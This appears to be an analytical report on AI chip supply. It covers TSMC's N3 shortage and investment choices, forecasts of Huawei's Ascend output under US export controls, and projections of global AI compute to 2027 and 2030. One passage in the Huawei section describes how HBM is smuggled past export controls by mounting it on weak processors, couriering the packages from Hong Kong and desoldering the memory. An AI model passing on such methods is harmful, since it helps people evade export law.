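TSMC estimates demand from both the size of the whole market and its customers' product plans, which it discusses with them at least two to three years before production. Cloud companies, which buy the finished accelerators, also ask TSMC for capacity directly. TSMC checks the progress of data centres too, and in October Wei said that the reports from American sites were good, according to 张. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reported that the company also looks at whether cloud companies can pay.

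TSMC is cautious because it pays for a factory whether or not anyone needs the wafers. Suppose a factory's machines cost $20 billion, which TSMC spreads over five years at $4 billion a year. At full capacity, the factory sells $10 billion of wafers a year and spends $2 billion on materials, electricity and other costs that rise with output.

| Share of factory in use | Sales ($ billion) | Running costs | Cost of machines | Profit |
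|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If output falls by a quarter, profit halves. In this example, TSMC gains $4 billion a year if customers fill the factory and loses $4 billion if it stands empty, so building makes sense only if the chance of filling it is above 50%.

TSMC's customers also earn money from these wafers. If chip designers and cloud companies would make another $12 billion a year from the factory's output, the industry as a whole gains $16 billion when the factory is full and loses $4 billion when it is empty. The industry therefore gains on average from building the factory if the chance of filling it is above 20%. When the chance is between 20% and 50%, TSMC is right not to build because it would lose money on average, but its customers have good reason to complain about the shortage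 because the industry would benefit from the factory.

Customers can narrow this gap by taking on some of the risk. If they agreed to pay half of the $4 billion loss from a year in which the factory sat empty, TSMC would build whenever the chance of filling it was above 33%. Nvidia already pays suppliers deposits and places orders it cannot cancel, but wafer orders usually cover a much shorter period than the life of a factory, so TSMC still bears most of the risk of building too much.

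TSMC limits that risk by keeping its plans flexible. It can convert machines from one process to another, so a wrong forecast for one process costs less. In July TSMC announced an additional $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. When an analyst asked for the timetable, Wei replied that it would "depend on the market situation". The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how many wafers TSMC will make in any particular year.

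A customer, rather than TSMC, may soon pay for a factory. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called TeraFab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use the project's capacity. 郑 reported that Wei would consider several forms of cooperation, but that Wei insisted TSMC run the factory. If Tesla and SpaceX owned the buildings and machines, they would bear the loss if demand faded.

### Was TSMC unprepared?

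Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC, on which every major accelerator designer relies, was "caught flat-footed" by surging AI demand. They pointed out that the AI boom began in late 2022 but that TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC's figures support them. The amounts for 2021 to 2023 in the table follow from the multi-year totals the company gave in January 2026.

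| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | 33 a year on average | not calculated |
| 2023 | 30.3 | not calculated |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | 60–64 | 34–36% |

TSMC invested less in each of the two years after ChatGPT's release than it had averaged in the two years before. Since 2024 its investment has stayed close to a third of revenue, growing roughly in step with sales. That is a sensible way to avoid overspending, but investment rises after demand does, and the new factories then take several more years to build.

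TSMC responds that it plans with discipline, to keep its factories well used "through the cycle". The case for that approach was strong in 2023, when the rest of the chip industry had a glut. According to DIGITIMES, Wei also told reporters in June 2026 that AI had developed far faster than anyone expected and that the whole supply chain had been too slow to respond.

The defence is weaker for 2024, when investment did not rise even though AI's share of revenue had already passed the level TSMC had forecast for about 2028. TSMC also says it knows its customers' product plans several years ahead, so it probably knew that several new accelerators would use N3, but it seems to have misjudged demand for them. More investment in 2024 could have added N3 wafers in 2026 or 2027, though nobody can say how many.

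One of TSMC's planning rules made the error worse. In April 2026 Wei said that TSMC historically did not add capacity for a process once it had reached the planned level. The rule works when phone makers adopt a process early and then move on to the next one, which leaves the older lines free for other customers. In 2026 accelerators moved to N3 while phone makers were still using it. TSMC has made an exception and is building more N3 factories.

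The shortage has not hurt TSMC financially. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and its third-quarter profit was 69% higher than a year earlier. TSMC still has a reason to end the shortage, because customers who cannot get wafers may turn to Samsung or Intel. At a news conference in June, Wei said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

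The latest investment budget is also a forecast. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so it has to spend $19.4 billion to $23.4 billion in the fourth to meet the budget. The most it has spent in a quarter so far this year is $15.7 billion. In July it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, but in October it described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight.

TSMC's equipment suppliers have had little warning. In September, a TSMC senior vice-president said the company's forecast of its equipment purchases had risen to 1.5 times the original estimate in the first quarter and 1.9 times by July, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). TSMC's budget for 2026 rose by only about 15% over the same period, so much of the extra equipment may be for delivery after 2026.

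### Why accelerators moved to N3 together

Nvidia made its Blackwell GPUs on a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. In 2026 its Rubin GPUs joined accelerators from four other designers on N3. The details in the table come from Chiam and colleagues.

| Designer | Accelerator | Move to N3 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI350X | Already on N3 by early 2026 |
| Google | TPU v7 | In production during 2025, with much higher volumes in 2026 |
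| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| Nvidia | Rubin | Production rising during 2026 |
| Meta | MTIA | Similar timing, at much lower volumes |

The designers had similar reasons. Their dies can hardly get any larger, so they need a process that makes circuits smaller to fit more on each die. Newer processes also use less electricity for the same calculation, which matters to customers who are short of power.

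N3 was the newest process suited to accelerators that were to ship in large numbers in 2026, because the next process, N2, reached volume production only in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, but the first version cost too much for the improvement it offered and had poor yields, a particular problem for large dies. TSMC then introduced a simpler and cheaper version, N3E, and more customers adopted it.

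Other parts of the AI server moved to N3 at the same time. Nvidia makes the Vera CPU in its Rubin racks on N3, and newer network switches use it too. TSMC also lists HBM base dies among the uses of N3. A forecast that counts only accelerators will underestimate how many N3 wafers AI needs.

A similar rush could follow on N2. AMD plans to use N2 for the computing dies of its MI400 accelerator, and phone makers are also moving to it. TSMC expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027.

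### Wafers taken from phones

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, counting accelerators, CPUs and networking chips, and that phones and PC processors would use most of the rest. They forecast that AI's share would reach 86% in 2027.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on other customers. They expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If those make up nearly all of the 40% that AI does not use, total N3 output is about 1.1 million wafers. If output grows by 25% in 2027 and AI's share is 86%, AI would use about 1.2 million wafers, 80% more than in 2026, and all other customers would get less than half as many as before. Some phone makers were going to leave N3 for N2 anyway, so part of this fall would be voluntary.

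Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers, but Chiam and colleagues wrote that AI customers were getting clear priority. TSMC's revenue by type of customer does not settle whether AI customers got priority, but its revenue from phone chips had not collapsed by the autumn.

| Period | Phone revenue ($ billion) | High-performance computing revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
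| 2025, quarterly average | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.8 | 31.8 |

High-performance computing includes accelerators and other processors for servers and PCs. Its revenue grew greatly while phone revenue held steady, so AI's growth came mainly from extra output and higher prices. However, phone revenue includes expensive new N2 wafers, so phone makers may have received fewer N3 wafers without the total falling.

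Rising memory prices were expected to reduce phone sales and free some N3 capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving 5% of phone makers' 2026 wafers to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs, and that moving 25% would allow about 700,000. The larger shift is about 109,000 wafers, which works out to 6.4 GPUs per wafer. The smaller shift works out to 4.6, but that figure is less reliable because of rounding.

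Both figures are surprisingly low. If Rubin's two processor dies are about as large as the B200's and 60% of them work, a wafer supplies 18 GPUs before any packaging losses, the same number as for the B200. Some of the difference may come from the other N3 chips in a Rubin rack, which has one CPU for every two GPUs and many switch chips. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that these other chips together use as much of a wafer as one additional large die per GPU.

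| Share of dies that work | GPUs per wafer, counting only GPU dies | GPUs per wafer, counting the other chips |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 14 |
| 60% | 18 | 12 |
| 40% | 12 | 8 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 |

A wafer would produce 6.4 GPUs at a yield of about 21% if only the GPU dies are counted, or 32% if the other chips are counted too. Epoch AI's yield range for the B200 is 40% to 70%. Rubin's yields could be lower because its process is newer, but 21% would be very poor for a chip in volume production. The same scenario implies about 14 of Google's TPU v7 per wafer, so the low figure is specific to Rubin. Chiam and colleagues probably assumed a low yield, included other chips, or both.

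The difference changes how much shifting wafers from phones to GPUs could ease the shortage. At 12 to 18 GPUs per wafer, moving a quarter of phone wafers would allow 1.3 to 2.0 million more Rubin GPUs, not 700,000. Nomura expected Nvidia to ship 1.63 million Rubin chips in 2026.

The GPUs would still need memory, as Chiam and colleagues acknowledged. At 288 gigabytes each, 2 million Rubin GPUs would use about 0.6 billion gigabytes of HBM. That would be around 15% of the year's supply if supply grew by 38%, the rate Goldman expected for demand. Even 700,000 GPUs would need about 5%, and customers had already reserved nearly all of the year's supply.

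### When more wafers will arrive

Until new factories open, TSMC can increase N3 output only by converting older lines and using its existing factories better. It is also closing two old factories that use smaller wafers and will use the space to support its advanced processes. New N3 factories will start volume production on the dates below.

| Factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
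| Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another new factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 |

These plans changed quickly during 2026. In January TSMC had not decided which process the second Japanese factory would use, and by April it had chosen N3. In October it added the second new Tainan factory and moved the start in Arizona forward slightly from the second half of 2027. The added Tainan factory is due to start within about 20 months of the announcement, but Wei has said that construction alone takes two to three years, so TSMC had presumably prepared the site or begun building before the announcement.

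A factory takes time to reach full output after volume production begins, and its first wafers take months to become accelerators. With the 16-week lag that Epoch AI uses, wafers made in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 would reach customers around the end of that year. Most of the extra N3 supply will therefore arrive in 2028 or later.

Forecasts of the shortage's length mostly fit these dates. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to be unable to fully meet demand for two years. In April, Mujtaba reported in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* that Wei expected shortages to continue into 2027 and beyond.

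Accounts of TSMC's October call differ about 2027. 박 reported that TSMC expected supply to be even tighter than in 2026, while 郑 reported that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. Both accounts must rest on answers to analysts, because the prepared remarks, which 张 reproduced in Chinese, include no forecast of the gap. 郑's account is the safer one to rely on because it attributes the statement to Wei personally and gives a reason for it, whereas 박 attributes the forecast only to the company. Both reporters agree that demand still exceeded supply.

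On 23 November, DIGITIMES reported that TSMC still could not meet demand for its advanced processes. The report covered a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to reassure businesses after bad news about AI. A TSMC senior vice-president said there that short-term fluctuations had not changed the industry's growth.

Analysts expect TSMC to keep increasing its investment. Their average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张. Almost none of that money will produce wafers before 2028. If customers want fewer accelerators by then, TSMC will have to pay for the unused factories.

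## Huawei's AI chips: forecasts of China's output under export controls

US export controls cut China off from most of the world's supply of accelerators, memory and chipmaking machines, and stop TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, China's largest designer of them. Forecasters therefore have to estimate China's output separately, and US officials use these estimates when they decide what American companies may sell there. Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, and the best later estimates are near the top of that range.

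### What the controls restrict

Nvidia sold weakened accelerators to China until the US banned those too, the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. Since February 2026 the US has let some Chinese customers buy the H200. Those sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (罗夏, 2026).

The controls also keep extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so its leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, which is slow and lowers yields. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade. McGuire (2025), testifying to a House committee, called the controls on chipmaking machines the most decisive leverage the United States has over China in technology.

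In December 2024 the US restricted sales of HBM to China, where no company could yet make it in volume. A surplus of memory or accelerators elsewhere can therefore ease a Chinese shortage only through smuggling or a change of policy.

### Forecasts for 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make its Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, and called the 200,000 figure far off.

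In these forecasts, "chip" can mean a processor die or a package. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one die, while the 910C has two in one package, so counting dies gives twice as many 910Cs as counting packages. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910B is worth about 0.35 H100-equivalents and a 910C about 0.8, based on rated arithmetic speed. The table uses those ratios.

| Forecast for 2025 | Packages | Dies | H100-equivalents |
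|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | up to 200,000 | 200,000–400,000 | 70,000–160,000 |
| Huawei's plans, according to Bloomberg | up to 700,000 | up to 1 million | up to 380,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 580,000 |

The range for Kessler depends on whether Huawei made only 910Bs or only 910Cs. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) gave figures of up to 1 million dies in total and about 300,000 910Cs, and the table assumes the other dies went into 910Bs. Bloomberg's sources counted dies that Huawei already had in stock.

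In the same units, the forecasts from Bloomberg's sources and Bernstein roughly agree. SemiAnalysis expected about 45% more computing power than Bernstein, mostly because it thought Huawei would make nearly twice as many 910Cs. Measured in computing power, Kessler's figure is still far below the others, at no more than 40% of Bernstein's.

### What Huawei shipped in 2025

IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents (range 450,000 to 620,000). Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis for the number of 910Cs, so its estimate does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's forecast.

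IDC's count has a different weakness, which is that it probably includes less powerful cards. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China that year, but the H20, Nvidia's main product for China, brought in only about $4.6 billion in the quarter before the ban, or about 400,000 cards at Epoch AI's price. Some of Huawei's 812,000 cards may also be weaker than a 910B.

Huawei's revenue is a useful check on estimates of its chip sales. The company took in $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). If Huawei sold 812,000 chips, the average price was about $9,200, close to the $8,500 that Epoch AI calculates for the main accelerator of its Chinese rival Cambricon. If it sold 200,000, the average was $37,500, which is hard to believe even if some of the revenue came from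 complete servers.

Huawei also announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "SuperPoDs" by September 2026, 罗夏 reported. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei sold other 910Cs in smaller systems.

Kessler's figure may have covered only chips made entirely within China, as Epoch AI suggests. The memory can't have been Chinese, because China made almost no HBM in 2025, but the figure could refer to chips with processors from SMIC. TSMC had already made many of the dies that Huawei used in 2025, and "production capacity" might reasonably exclude those. Even if that explains the figure, it was a poor answer to lawmakers asking whether China was gaining ground.

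Other Chinese companies together shipped about as many cards as Huawei. Of the 1.65 million cards IDC counted from all Chinese vendors, 265,000 came from Alibaba's T-Head and 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Only Cambricon's figure, among these three, can be checked against company accounts. Epoch AI derives about 110,000 accelerators from Cambricon's annual report, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s because each has roughly a quarter of an H100's speed.

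### Processors: foreign stock and SMIC's yields

Before the US tightened its rules, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, in breach of the export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that these were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

This stock of TSMC dies could have covered Huawei's entire output in 2024 and 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's own production figures. Huawei's chips needed about 550,000 dies in 2024 and about 1.46 million in 2025. If a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 million dies in total. Some of those came from SMIC, so Huawei probably entered 2026 with TSMC dies left over.

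After that, Huawei depends on SMIC, where yield matters more than the number of wafers. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. The table applies the same defect density to Huawei's much larger AI dies and uses simple geometry to calculate the number of dies per wafer.

| | 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
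| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

Huawei's 2026 generation, the Ascend 950, therefore gets about three and a half times as many working dies from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason. The resulting chip is slower, with a 950 worth about 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.8 for the 910C.

Even at 14 working dies per wafer, SMIC could have made all the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips with about 8,700 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and forecast 60,000 for 2026. It concluded that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck.

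Huawei disagrees, at least in public. According to 罗夏, Yu Chengdong, a senior executive, has admitted that China's advanced factories cannot meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips. SMIC also makes processors for Cambricon and others. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to free capacity by making fewer phone chips, but Huawei has kept selling phones.

### Memory: the stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including those Samsung rushed out in December 2024, and would run out by the end of 2025. They therefore expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025.

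Epoch AI concludes that some of the stockpile lasted longer. It assumes that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, and that a fifth of packages fail.

| Step | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile (13 million stacks) | 208 |
| Huawei's share | 166 |
| Used for chips made in late 2024 and 2025 | 122 |
| Left for 2026 | 45 |

At 128 gigabytes per chip, the remainder is enough for about 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks memory smuggled in during 2025 saved some of the stockpile. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would have been enough for only about 150,000 chips, before counting smuggled memory.

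### Forecasts for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 differ at least as much as those for 2025, and the year is not over.

| Date | Forecaster | Huawei's output in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 200,000–240,000 |
| September 2025 | Huawei's plans, according to Bloomberg | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 four-die chips | about 640,000 |
| April 2026 | DIGITIMES | more than 1.06 million | not calculated |
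| June 2026 | Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 210,000–550,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that convert only roughly to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI rates a B300 as 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 in low-precision arithmetic, so the institute's range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s. DIGITIMES forecast 2.123 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors, more than half of them from Huawei. That was 136% more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about 900,000. This is little more than half of IDC's count, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out many of the weaker cards.

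SemiAnalysis's forecast assumed no smuggling and was probably much too low. Epoch AI's estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, and it shows where the extra chips came from.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
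| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

SemiAnalysis was close on the number of chips that Chinese HBM could support, but it wrongly treated HBM as indispensable. It had rejected slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed, so the chip can work with half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. RTHK (2026) reported in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it and that Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 during the year.

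That figure was a plan, and Epoch AI uses it as its estimate of the chip's production. Revenue again allows a rough check. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on the orders it had by the spring. At the early-2026 price of about 60,000 yuan, or $9,000, sales of 750,000 950PR chips would bring in $6.7 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, 320,000 950DT chips would bring in another $6.4 billion. The total of $13.1 billion exceeds Huawei's expected revenue even without any 910Cs. Later orders and price rises could close the gap, as could chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud, which bring in no sales revenue. If these don't account for the difference, Epoch AI's count is too high.

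### China's own HBM

By October 2025 CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. By January 2026 TrendForce reported that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers had delayed production. CXMT missed its target of the first half of 2026, and Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company had not yet placed orders for mass production.

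Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it. If Downing is right, the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's total are doubtful. Without them, the total falls to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100-equivalents, which is still more than three times what SemiAnalysis forecast.

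The HBM shortage is affecting Huawei's customers. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. The report also said that Huawei's next flagship chip, the 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung and SK Hynix say that they comply with the export rules.

The report describes how smugglers exploit a gap in US export controls. The US bans exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own, but whether it restricts a finished package depends on the processor inside. Packaging firms outside mainland China attach the memory to processors too weak for the rules to cover, and couriers carry the packages over the border from Hong Kong. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens and lift the memory off, often damaging it.

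A Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for a stack of HBM3E, nearly twice the September spot price elsewhere. A year earlier, a stack had cost several hundred dollars. The price increase also makes it harder to estimate how much memory is smuggled. Epoch AI bases its estimate, which it calls highly speculative, on unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. The broker's quote is about $110 per gigabyte for a 36-gigabyte stack. Smugglers probably keep much of the difference, but if the distributors now charge more than $15 per gigabyte, the same revenue means they sold less memory.

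Prices of finished chips show the same shortage. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August.

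Huawei's output could fall once the foreign memory is gone. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei could raise that total by making more chips like the 950PR. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (27 November 2026) reported that Huawei would present an HBM design with twice the pin density of its rivals' current products, but the design would not in itself add manufacturing capacity.

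### Who had reason to give a high or low figure

Kessler's office enforces the controls, and a low figure suggested that they were working. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) described the testimony as a response to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground. Kessler also warned them against "a false sense of security", which suggests that he was not only trying to reassure them.

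Six months later, high estimates of Huawei's strength supported a different policy. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report on the decision to allow H200 sales, which said White House officials had weighed estimates of Huawei's production capacity and found that its 384-chip system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The Huawei system uses more than five times as many chips. If Huawei can supply China anyway, banning Nvidia's chips achieves little and reduces American sales. Nvidia similarly warns investors that its exclusion from China helps competitors win customers and developers.

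SemiAnalysis wanted tighter controls on memory. Its high figure for 2025 showed what Huawei could do with foreign HBM, and its low one for 2026 what would happen without it. Feith used the think tank's low estimate to argue that China struggles to make advanced chips in quantity. Huawei gains from looking like a reliable supplier, because customers have to rewrite software to use its chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but he gave no market share. His admission that Huawei still falls far short of Chinese demand is more credible, since it gives customers a reason to look elsewhere.

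## Long-range projections of computing power to 2027 and 2030

Developers have made AI models more capable largely by training them with more computing power, so people who forecast AI progress need to know how many chips will exist years ahead. Three projections, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, are specific enough to compare with later figures. One extrapolated Nvidia's revenue growth, one estimated how many chips manufacturers could make by 2030, and one forecast the world's stock of chips at the end of 2027.

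### Nvidia's revenue at 50% a year

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people do. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten events, including a 46% chance of a massive increase in chip and electricity production. They extrapolated the growth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 50% a year, a pace they considered aggressive.

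The table starts from Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2023, which covers most of 2022. Epoch AI took the actual figures up to fiscal 2026 from Nvidia's accounts.

| Fiscal year | At 50% growth ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2024 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| 2025 | 33.8 | 115.3 |
| 2026 | 50.6 | 131.4 in the first nine months |
| 2027 | 75.9 | 75.2 in a single quarter |

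Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026 almost matched the projection for the whole year. Four such quarters would bring in about $300 billion, four times the projection, and would mean that revenue had more than doubled each year on average since fiscal 2023. Most of the error dates from the first two years, when revenue rose 7.7-fold instead of the projected 2.25-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had extended a growth rate from before the AI boom.

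Their judgement that 50% annual growth is aggressive is easier to defend over the 20 years they cared about. Growth at that rate would multiply revenue by about 3,300 and take Nvidia's data-centre business to $50 trillion a year, roughly half of current world output. Because revenue grew so fast at the start, it would now need to grow by only 38% a year to reach that figure in fiscal 2043.

The error also has little effect on their conclusion. If they had treated the increase in chips and electricity as certain, the overall probability would have been 0.9% instead of 0.4%. A fourfold error in revenue is small compared with their main uncertainty, which was how much computing power human-level AI would need. They thought manufacturing would be easy if it took about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it took about a billion. The four largest American designers of accelerators used around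 400,000 processor wafers in 2025, so the industry has already passed the easy case. At the 2025 rate, the world would take about 300 years to make a billion advanced wafers.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips sold

The other two projections are of computing power, which chip companies do not report. Epoch AI estimates it in *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the main Chinese designers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's.

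For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with each quarter's revenue from computing products, excluding networking equipment. It divides that revenue among chip models using what Nvidia has told investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, about $23.3 billion in B300 sales at $43,000 each gives 541,000 GPUs. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these GPUs are equivalent to 1.37 million H100s.

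The price is a weak point because Nvidia does not publish it. If the true average were 10% lower, the count would be 11% higher. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its revenue pays for other components.

Epoch AI's method can be checked against Jensen Huang's shipment figures up to October 2025. Huang reported 3 million Blackwells and 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The method gives 4.3 million Hoppers but about 15% fewer Blackwells than Huang reported. Its total number of GPUs is only 2% too low, but its total computing power is about 7% too low because a Blackwell has more computing power than a Hopper. The method therefore works well for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the world's computing power.

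Estimates for the other chip designers are less certain. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Google on the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's chips, and is least confident in its figures for Amazon.

The table adds up the quarterly median estimates in Epoch AI's data. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's later estimate that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

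| Year | Added during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold by year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |

The totals leave out chips from before 2022, and the data for most companies other than Nvidia and Google begin in 2024. The totals also count chips when companies sell them, not when customers switch them on. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

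Estimates of the growth rate have come down. In early 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period included 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. In October 2026 Epoch AI put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. If companies sold 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, the total at the end of 2027 will be about 206 million if sales grow 3.3-fold a year and about 135 million if they grow 2.5-fold.

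Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is running. A November 2026 comparison listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page takes both into account. In that comparison, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A projection in H100-equivalents can therefore be accurate and still understate growth in the work the chips can do.

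### AI 2027's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own research within about two years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the computing power those companies would have. It projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

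That rate is the product of two others. Dean expected the work chips do per square millimetre of silicon to grow 1.35-fold a year, extending a trend that Epoch AI had measured, and the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold a year. Growth in area depends on packaging and HBM. TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. Dean expected both to grow faster, doubling each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

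| Date | Dean (million H100-equivalents) | From Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
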